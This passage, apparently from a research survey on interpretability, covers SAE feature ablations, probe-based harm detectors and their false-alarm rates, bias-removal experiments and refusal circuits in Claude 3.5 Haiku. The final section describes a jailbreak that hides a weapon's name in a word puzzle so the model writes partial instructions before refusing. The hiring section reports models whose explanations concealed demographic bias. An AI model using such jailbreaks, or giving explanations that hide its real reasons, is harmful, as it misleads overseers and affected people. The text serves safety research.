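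Even when researchers agree on which parts of a network produce a behaviour, they may disagree about how those parts compute it. For example, a network that outputs yes when exactly one of two features is on might compute "at least one, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Both procedures give the same answers on all four possible inputs. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for very small networks that compute such logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could fit several interpretations.

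A replacement model can also match the original model while computing its results differently. Suppose D in the original model copies P, a feature for female pronouns, and every female pronoun in the transcoder's training texts comes with a female first name, which has its own feature N. A transcoder that computes D from N makes no errors on those texts. On a new text with both a pronoun and a name, it still gives the right value for D, so the graph has no error node and attributes D to the name. Only an intervention in the original model would reveal the mistake, because ablating N there would not change D.

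Interventions can also create effects that never occur in ordinary text. Let D = max(0, U − 5), and suppose U never exceeds 3 in ordinary text, so D is always 0. If a researcher steers U to 30, ten times its normal maximum, D jumps to 25, and the experiment seems to show a pathway that never operates in practice. Many of the interventions described so far use values like this, including the Golden Gate Bridge experiment and the swap of Texas for California. Zero can also be an unnatural value if the feature is always active on the kind of text being studied. Copying the value from another real text is safer, but that value may still never occur together with the model's other activations.

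### Ablating single features

Most recent tests concern individual features, not the links between them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the easiest kind of feature to check, one that responds to a single word and its variants. If the model uses such a feature, removing it should lower the model's score for that word.

The researchers tested six models of up to 9 billion parameters, using SAEs from three families (groups that share a training recipe). They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, removed each feature wherever it was active, and compared the drop in score with the drop from removing randomly chosen features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more.

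That is good evidence that these features usually have some effect, but the effect is often tiny. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the largest category, the average fall was 0.063, which reduces a word's odds relative to any other word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the score by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had the largest effects, with an average fall of 0.522.

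In one Gemma model, removing a feature from a late layer did 13 to 30 times more damage to the word's final score than removing one from an early layer. Early removals disturbed the intermediate layers more, so a researcher who looked only at the output could overlook an early feature that starts many pathways.

Ablation results differed between SAE families, which complicates pathway tracing. Cho and colleagues removed a word's feature and checked whether the word kept roughly its old rank, as read from the same layer. With LlamaScope SAEs, it did so for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features in the layer carried nearly the same information. With GemmaScope SAEs, the figure was 62–71% on two Gemma 2 models. However, the full-depth LlamaScope tests used different language models, and the GemmaScope figure rose to 91% on a small Gemma 3 model, so the difference may be due to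 the models as well as the SAEs. Researchers who switch to another set of SAEs should repeat the ablations.

Other work has found much larger effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights alone to predict which words a feature promotes. They then ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a feature active at the same position whose weights pointed to no coherent group of words. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change in the score was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most strongly, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over every place where it was active. This difference probably explains much of the gap, since testing a feature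 on its strongest examples can greatly overstate its effect on ordinary text.

### From one prompt to the next

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure that follows features from discovery to use. Researchers first state what would count as success, then extract the features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features work as monitors.

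Munigety, an independent researcher, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2 Small using 2,000 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each of the 16 names in the set, the SAE had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. On the usual evidence, these would count as the features for who receives the drink.

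Ablating one of these name features reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7, and hardly affected sentences about other people. When Munigety ablated fifteen of them together, the model still chose correctly 98% of the time. He concludes that the model has redundant pathways. It may well have, but this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten strongest features belong to ten different names, so ablating all ten removes about one relevant feature from each sentence about those names and none from sentences about the other six. If each feature matters only for its own name, ablating ten should reduce the average preference by about 0.67 × 10/16, or 0.42, which is close to the measured fall of 0.39. A proper test of redundancy would remove several features for the same name.

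The results on reworded sentences are more informative. When Munigety changed the frame to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to", the coarse circuit carried over better than the features did. The same features were still strongly active, but ablating them had less than half the effect it had on the original wording (0.42 compared with 0.89 in this test). For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The most important attention head, however, worked almost as well as before.

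None of the ten chosen features was the most active for any of eight names missing from the SAE's training sentences. Three other features were the most active instead. Munigety's search had not selected them because it ranked features by how well they picked out the original names. Further training can also change a feature's effects, so a result from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

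When used as monitors, the features separated the test sentences perfectly under both wordings. This fits the earlier point that detection doesn't require influence, but the test was very easy. The name did not appear in the sentences that should not have set off the monitor, so a simple word search would also have scored perfectly.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a group of features can affect how well a model performs a task. They looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever words the examples contained. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words, and the model has to spot a pair and give its label. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, ablating nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100%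 to 18.4%, while ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The chosen features did more damage than the random ones in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type, although in the weakest case accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the chosen features and 98.3% after ablating the random ones.

The researchers then tested whether each feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed it in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature controls one concept, the scores should change in a similar way each time. Of 239 features tied to copying, rule-following and translation, only three did this. Features tied to facts about cities and countries had somewhat more regular effects. About a fifth of the 10,632 with enough data had effects with some simple structure, but only 25 consistently pushed the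 output in one direction.

A feature can have a function even if its effect is inconsistent. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Because effects can vary like this, researchers can't safely use a feature's description or a single prompt to predict what steering it will do. The same concern applies to a link in an attribution graph, which usually comes from one prompt.

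### Whether features are the right units

None of the experiments in the last two sections held a named downstream feature fixed, so they do not establish whether the features act through the pathways a graph would show. They also rest on the assumption that SAE features are sensible units.

One way to check that assumption is to compare a trained SAE with one that has learned very little. Korznikov and colleagues did this in 2026 by freezing parts of SAEs at their random starting values. According to Hoang and colleagues, these SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at editing the model's behaviour and at classifying text from a few features. Success on those two tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, though some trained features may still be meaningful. Studies of SAE features should include a random SAE for comparison.

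Another difficulty is that there may be no single correct list of features, as Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones miss, and features that look basic can be split further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, was split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A pathway that runs through "Einstein" in one graph could therefore run through those three features in another, and both graphs could be accurate at different levels of detail.

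The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, is one of the few standard tests that score circuits. One part measures how well a method finds the components that carry out a task. Gradient-based estimates did well, as did methods that learn which components can be switched off. Another part measures how well a method finds where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried digit in a sum. A method trained to find that value did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's raw activations. These results support estimating effects with gradients more than they support using SAE features as the units to trace. MIB's circuits consist mostly of whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether links between features are accurate.

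### Comparisons with simpler tools

A feature can be real and still not be worth using. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods of detecting a concept in a text and of steering a model to write about it. It used two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. An AI judge gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't do well just by making the model repeat the concept.

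Asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples. For detection, one of the best and simplest methods was to take the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and use the resulting direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the published descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

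Those descriptions may be part of the problem, because they generally cover what a feature responds to, which can differ from what it does to the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for features whose activity matched the topic tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each remaining feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to the fine-tuning result from AxBench but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

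Their result shows that poor feature selection had hidden some of what SAEs can do. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, whereas a safety researcher starts with a particular fault and may not find a good feature for it. The selection also required labelled data, and the main attraction of an SAE is that it can find features without labels.

Detecting harmful requests is closer to a real safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying this in 2025 with SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. They compared it with a simpler method, a *linear probe*, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples that computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. They expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, since it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant quirks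 of the training data.

The SAE features did worse than a linear probe, which was almost perfect even on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information.

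The features did help the researchers spot a flaw in their data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a classifier could have relied on formatting instead of harmfulness. The researchers fixed this before running the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. Still, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could identify misleading patterns of this kind about as well. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE-based classifiers did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, where SAEs might have been expected to have an advantage.

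After these results and similar ones elsewhere, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They thought SAEs could still help people investigate mysterious failures, but doubted that SAEs, transcoders and related methods would transform the field.

Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputed what the probing experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, because a rule based on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one based on many. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier should ignore, as he and his colleagues had done with gender. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change of priorities was based on several failed applications, not just this one, and that such a large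 gap still suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks accepted part of the criticism. Simple methods had matched SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had once looked impressive, and searching the training data had worked well in one audit. He took some of these results as evidence that interpretability in general is needed less often than he had thought. But he still saw a use for it where a developer can't collect examples that separate the fault from legitimate behaviour. It might be very hard, for example, to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that gives the answer it considers correct from one that gives the answer it expects the user to consider correct, and a linear probe needs such a dataset. Another participant doubted that this would come up often, since a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into creating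 the data.

I think the comparison depends mainly on whether developers have labelled examples, because all the simpler detectors above learn from them. The evidence favours a linear probe when such examples are available. These benchmarks don't show which method is better without them, because the benchmarks supplied the labels.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 shows a model doing something harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful transcripts while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

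Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of harmful examples than a developer would see in real use. If half the transcripts were harmful, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% for even half the alarms to be correct.

Small tests can't establish a false-alarm rate that low. Munigety tested each monitor on 200 sentences that should not have set it off. If a detector raises no false alarms in 200 independent tries, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every harmful transcript.

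Running a second check on the flagged transcripts would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the transcripts that both checks flagged would be harmful, though this would mean missing about 10% of the harmful ones. Google DeepMind suggests a similar approach, using probes that need little compute to check everything and slower interpretability work only for suspicious cases. But two checks that read the same activations may well make mistakes on the same texts, and then the second would remove far fewer of the false alarms.

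## Experiments on removing social bias

Social bias is a convenient fault for testing ways to repair a model, because researchers can change only a name or a pronoun in a text and see whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

### Locating gender bias in GPT-2

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one early study to use indirect effects in language models. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head in GPT-2 as a mediator, the role the aspirin plays in this example.

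In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3% and "she" at 22%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change when the text keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it would have had for "man". The direct effect is the proportional change when the word becomes "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value, so any remaining change has to come by other routes.

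In GPT-2 Small, intervening on 4% of the neurons had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Most of these neurons were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. But this experiment doesn't isolate the stereotype. "He" ought to follow "man", so a model with no stereotype about nurses would also show a large effect. If its ratio were 1 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man", the total effect would still be 12.1. Some of these neurons may represent the ordinary meaning of "man".

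The experiment on attention heads avoids this problem. It used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" shouldn't affect which continuation is more likely, so any effect is evidence of a stereotype. Intervening on 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two neighbouring middle layers. The total effect was about four times as large in the biggest GPT-2 model as in GPT-2 Small.

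Vig and colleagues did not try to remove the bias. They measured the effect through one component or group of components at a time and suggested tracing specific paths as future work.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used their feature circuits to remove a bias from the classifier described earlier, with a method they call SHIFT. The classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses from biographies of only male professors and female nurses. It averages Pythia-70M's activations over a biography and uses a weighted sum of the result to choose a profession.

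The task is hard because the training data has no examples that break the link between gender and profession, such as male nurses, so more training on the same data does not push the classifier away from using gender. Many remedies for this kind of bias work by giving extra weight to such examples, so they cannot be used here.

The researchers traced a circuit for the classifier's correct answers and found 67 features. To judge whether a profession classifier ought to use each feature, they read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They removed a feature that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In total, they judged 55 of them irrelevant and set those to zero.

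As an optional last step, they retrained the weighted sum on the same biased biographies. This can help because the ablations have removed much of the gender information from the activations, and the classifier has to rely on other information to predict the labels.

The table shows the results on balanced biographies. The gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender. The ideal is 50%, since half the people in each profession are women.

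| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) | Uses balanced labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | No |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | No |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | No |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | No |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | No |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | Yes |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | Yes |
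| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | Yes |

*Concept bottleneck probing* is the main alternative to SHIFT that needs no balanced labels. The researchers picked 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and gave a classifier only the similarities between each biography's activations and the activations for those words. This method removed much of the bias, but less than SHIFT did.

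The two *skylines* have an unfair advantage because they use the balanced labels to select the 55 features or neurons that contribute most to predicting gender. SHIFT matched the feature skyline on average and beat it for the worst-served group, so choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with the balanced labels. The neuron skyline did much worse because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession. SHIFT with retraining came close to the *oracle*, a classifier trained directly on the balanced labels.

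Because the four groups are the same size, the remaining bias can be calculated from the table. The average accuracy for male professors and female nurses, who fit the stereotype, is the profession figure plus the gender figure, minus 50. For female professors and male nurses, who don't fit it, the average is the profession figure minus the gender figure, plus 50. The original classifier was right about 99.3% of the time for people who fit the stereotype and 24.5% for people who didn't. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining brought them to 95.1% and 91.1%, leaving a gap of 4 percentage points.

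The researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, and removed 43 of the 46 features in its circuit. The classifier's answers then matched gender 51.5% of the time, down from 81.9%, but its accuracy on professions rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. For people who fit the stereotype, accuracy fell from about 99.6% to 77.5%, so the ablations must have also removed useful information about professions. Retraining raised overall accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. Without retraining, SHIFT did worse than concept bottleneck probing, which reached 90.2% overall and 86.7% for the worst group.

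SHIFT shows that people can remove an unwanted signal without labelled counterexamples. But the researchers knew the unwanted signal was gender because they had built the dataset around it, and pronouns and women's names are easy to recognise. A less obvious signal could easily survive. For example, whoever judges the features might keep one for formal phrasing because it seems a reasonable clue that someone is a professor, although Shan and Mueller found that features for formal phrasing contribute to stereotypes about race and gender.

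The method also makes little use of causal pathways. The researchers used the circuit to shortlist features, but then removed whole features, as with U1 in the nurse example. They didn't test whether any feature acted through another. They measured only the classifier's accuracy, so the results don't show whether the edited language model could still use the right pronouns.

### Automated judges and better autoencoders

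A person can read 67 features in an afternoon, but checking many circuits in large models would take far longer. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted a way to compare SAEs, on the principle that a better SAE should let them remove gender more cleanly.

The AI judge was given the five passages that activated a feature most strongly and the five tokens it promoted most, then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could be lower on new features if the researchers calculated these figures from the same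 60 examples they used to adjust the instructions. The judge also tended to rate related features as unrelated, which could cause the procedure to delete a feature that the classifier needs for recognising professions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B it scores only 0.30 before retraining.

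Karvonen and colleagues found that ablating SAE features improved biased classifiers in both models, and that newer SAE designs worked better than the standard one. With a newer design, a single SAE at one layer was enough for good results, whereas Marks and colleagues had used SAEs throughout the model. Using one SAE is convenient, but it weakens the case for tracing, because the classifier takes that SAE's output directly as input. Each feature's effect is then a simple multiplication, with no pathway to trace.

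They also tried a faster version without the judge, training a second classifier to predict gender and ablating the features that contributed most to that prediction. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge may add little when the aim is to rank SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also selects features without a judge, to avoid its cost and possible biases.

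This shortcut changes what the test measures. Training a gender classifier requires gender labels, so someone must already suspect that gender is the unwanted signal. The automated score measures how well an SAE separates gender from profession, but not whether a judge can spot an unwanted signal that nobody has labelled, which was the main attraction of SHIFT.

Karvonen and colleagues proposed a second test that measures side effects more directly. They train a separate classifier for each of several related categories, ablate the features for one category, and check how the other classifiers are affected. If the SAE separates the categories well, only the classifier for the ablated category should get worse. The newer SAE designs did better on this test too. However, the best number of active features per token differed between the two tests, so an SAE tuned for one may not be the best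 for the other.

Better SAEs can also catch more of the unwanted signal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. Without retraining the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the original SAEs. The specialised SAEs had features for some of the activity that the original ones had left in error nodes. After retraining, however, accuracy was 89.5% and 89.0% respectively, so in this case a quick retraining gave nearly the same benefit as better features.

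### Removing stereotypes but keeping knowledge

Shan and Mueller tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without removing useful information about things like gender. A model with no information about gender would have no gender bias, but it could not choose the right pronoun when translating a sentence about Maria.

They gave the model lists of eight names or eight jobs and told it to write a race or gender label after each. Labelling a name tests knowledge of how people use names, and the model was right 94.9% of the time for race and 87.3% for gender. Jobs have no race or gender, so the researchers counted any departure from equal use of the labels as bias. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

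Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

where P(c) is the share of answers that use label c and R(c) is the equal share. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the model labels nurses "female" half the time, 0.53 if it does so nine times in ten, and 1 if it always does. A model that chose labels at random would score well, which is why the researchers also needed the test on names.

They compared two main ways of choosing which features to ablate. *Attribution* selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. *Correlation* selects the features whose activity best tracks the demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer. The comparison tests whether it matters that a feature influences the answer rather than just being active. In both cases, they ablated the top 100 features per layer at the last token of the name or job.

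| Features found on | Selected by | Accuracy on names (%) | Change in job bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race labels for names | Attribution | 94.9 → 92.9 | −34.2% |
| Race labels for names | Correlation | 94.9 → 95.2 | +23.6% |
| Race labels for names | Both | 94.9 → 95.1 | +96.0% |
| Race labels for jobs | Attribution | 94.9 → 94.3 | −23.1% |
| Race labels for jobs | Correlation | 94.9 → 81.1 | +11.1% |
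| Gender labels for names | Attribution | 87.3 → 88.0 | −6.1% |
| Gender labels for names | Correlation | 87.3 → 87.5 | −4.4% |

For race, attribution clearly worked better. Removing the features that best tracked race increased the bias and, in one case, also badly damaged the model's ability to recognise names. Removing the features selected by both methods nearly doubled the racial bias, although the researchers had thought these might be the most precise targets.

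The effects differed greatly between jobs, which the averages don't show. Removing race features reduced bias for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. The 6.1% reduction in gender bias came almost entirely from three jobs. The bias measure fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors, but nearly all of the 41 jobs were unchanged. Averaged over all 41 jobs, those three falls come to 0.041, compared with a total measured improvement of 0.042.

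Attribution failed on education. The researchers asked the model which degree each job requires and compared its answers with United States labour statistics, since education is often relevant to a job. Ablating the features chosen by attribution increased the mismatch by 75.5%. The model defaulted to the most common answer and assigned every teacher a bachelor's degree, although it had previously given a quarter of them a master's. Ablating the features chosen by correlation reduced the mismatch by 30.7%, but it also produced some odd answers. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral-level degree, and after this ablation it gave 29% of them only a bachelor's.

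Shan and Mueller also measured how the ablations affected the quality of the output, using *perplexity*, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. Attribution raised perplexity by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation. The ablation with the best result for race raised it by only 3.4%. Removing the features for labelling jobs by gender raised it by 70.5% and reduced bias by 3.5%.

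It is unclear how far these results carry over to other uses of the model. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with the label before the name or job, removing race features reduced accuracy on names and increased racial bias. A fix that works only when the label comes second would be of little use in ordinary conversation. A test on 720 sentences with ambiguous pronouns was more encouraging. On the 240 that contradict a gender stereotype, removing the features selected by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. But every selection method raised it to at least 78.3%, and the comparison included no randomly chosen features, so the improvement may not depend much on which features the researchers removed.

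### Hiring decisions

The experiments so far use artificial tasks. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studies hiring, a use that could directly affect people. Models decided whether to interview job applicants whose applications differed only in signals of race or gender, such as names. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

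The instructions worked in simple prompts, where interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The bias returned when the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Where bias appeared, it consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's page made little difference, although the researchers had suspected it was responsible.

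The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They did not use SAE features. Instead they used the scaled difference between two groups' average activations on a separate set of synthetic texts as a direction for race or gender, much like the simple detector that did well in AxBench. At every layer and token, they moved the activation v along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

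v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, v·u is the position of the activation v along u, and b is the midpoint between the groups' average positions. For example, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the average positions are 2 and 4, so b is 3. An activation of (5, 2.5) has position 5, which is 2 above b, so subtracting 2u moves it to (3.8, 0.9), which has position 3. The edit gives every applicant's activation the same position along u, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

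Ordinary ablation would set the position to 0, which in this example is far from both groups. In preliminary tests, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint avoided this problem, although it still had some drawbacks.

With the edit, the gap in interview rates was usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. When college affiliation signalled race, the unedited models favoured applicants from alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this bias too, even though the race direction came from texts that used names and similar signals. This suggests that the direction captures something more general than names. The result also matters in practice because deleting names from résumés would leave the college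 in place.

The researchers measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is stronger evidence of a useful repair than the earlier experiments provide, because the models are larger and the edit worked on résumés unlike the texts used to find the directions. The edited models also received the anti-bias instructions, so the results show that editing helps where instructions alone fail, but not how editing alone compares with prompting. Karvonen and Marks report, however, that Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by only about 50% when they removed race information from two smaller models, and that the result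 generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts generally had no detailed job descriptions. MMLU is also a poor test for the most likely side effect, which is that the model gets worse at tasks where race and gender are relevant. A model could keep its MMLU score while getting worse at matching pronouns or discussing a discrimination complaint. Shan and Mueller's test on names comes closer to checking for this.

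### What each experiment removes

The experiments differ in how much of the model they change and which kinds of damage they could have detected. The table also includes the two experiments on links described earlier, although the one by Li and colleagues was about toxic text.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | How they chose it | Side effects they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 55 features in Pythia-70M, 43 in Gemma-2-2B | Traced effect, then human judgement | Accuracy on professions |
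| Karvonen and colleagues | Up to 50 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B | Effect on a classifier, with or without an AI judge | Accuracy on the intended task and on related categories |
| Shan and Mueller | 100 features per layer | Attribution, correlation or a combination | Recognition of names, perplexity, valid labels |
| Karvonen and Marks | One direction each for race and gender, at every layer and token | Difference between group averages | General knowledge, acceptance rates |
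| Li and colleagues | 12 links between heads and layers | Automatic search | Prediction of ordinary text |
| Prama and colleagues | The top 1% of links between components | Estimated effect on the bias | Grammar, common sense, prediction of ordinary text |

The hiring experiment achieved the most convincing reduction in bias without tracing any pathway, but it needed texts labelled by race and gender, which SHIFT did not. The studies used different models and measured different side effects, so their results are not enough to rank the methods.

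The repair that worked best in the nurse example was cutting one link between two features, but none of the six experiments tried this. To test it, researchers would have to cut one feature's influence on another in a real model, then see how this changes both the biased decision and the other tasks that use the upstream feature.

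## Traces of single prompts in a production model

The bias experiments all began with a known fault, but an attribution graph can also begin with a single unexplained response. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the March 2025 study that the Dallas example comes from, contains several such traces relevant to safety. Lindsey and colleagues produced them using Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. Far stronger models exist now, and they may well refuse, reason and make mistakes differently.

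The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

### From a dangerous request to a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Its refusals usually began with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to produce the word "I".

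In the graph, features for the words in the request helped activate features for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia. Those helped activate features for harmful requests in general, which in turn helped activate refusal features that promoted "I". Features for the conversation format, which are active whenever a person is talking to the assistant, also contributed to the refusal. The format and refusal features suppressed another group of features that promotes warnings to the user.

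The researchers then suppressed three of these groups in turn:

- Without the features for the dangers of the mixture, the model wrote the advertisement. Activity fell in both the refusal features and the warning features. The model did add a warning later, because the intervention didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own response.
- Without the general harmful-request features, the model didn't refuse immediately either. But the danger features were still active, and the response read more like a public safety notice than an advertisement.
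- Without the conversation-format features, nothing held back the warning features, and the model opened with a warning.

Each result fits the group's place in the graph. As in the Dallas example, the effects were too selective to come from general disruption.

The researchers also looked for the same structure beyond this prompt. They used the transcoder's weights to estimate how strongly features are connected in general, and traced these connections upstream from a harmful-request feature to features for assassination, criminals and blackmail. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. The features for particular harms were active mostly on ordinary text, while the harmful-request features were active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features.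 The researchers suggest that the model first learns about many separate harms from general text, and that later training connects them to a single category of request to refuse.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes related work on other models. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that could steer a model towards or away from refusing, and Lee and colleagues traced the upstream SAE features that activate it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the refusal features fell into several loose groups by what they write to the residual stream. A fix that adjusts one direction might miss some of the mechanism.

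### How a jailbreak delays the refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when asked directly how to make a certain weapon. Features for the weapon and for the word "make" together activated features for making that weapon, which led to the harmful-request and refusal features. A jailbreak prompt instead hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle and asked for an immediate answer. The model solved the puzzle and wrote a sentence of partial instructions before refusing to continue.

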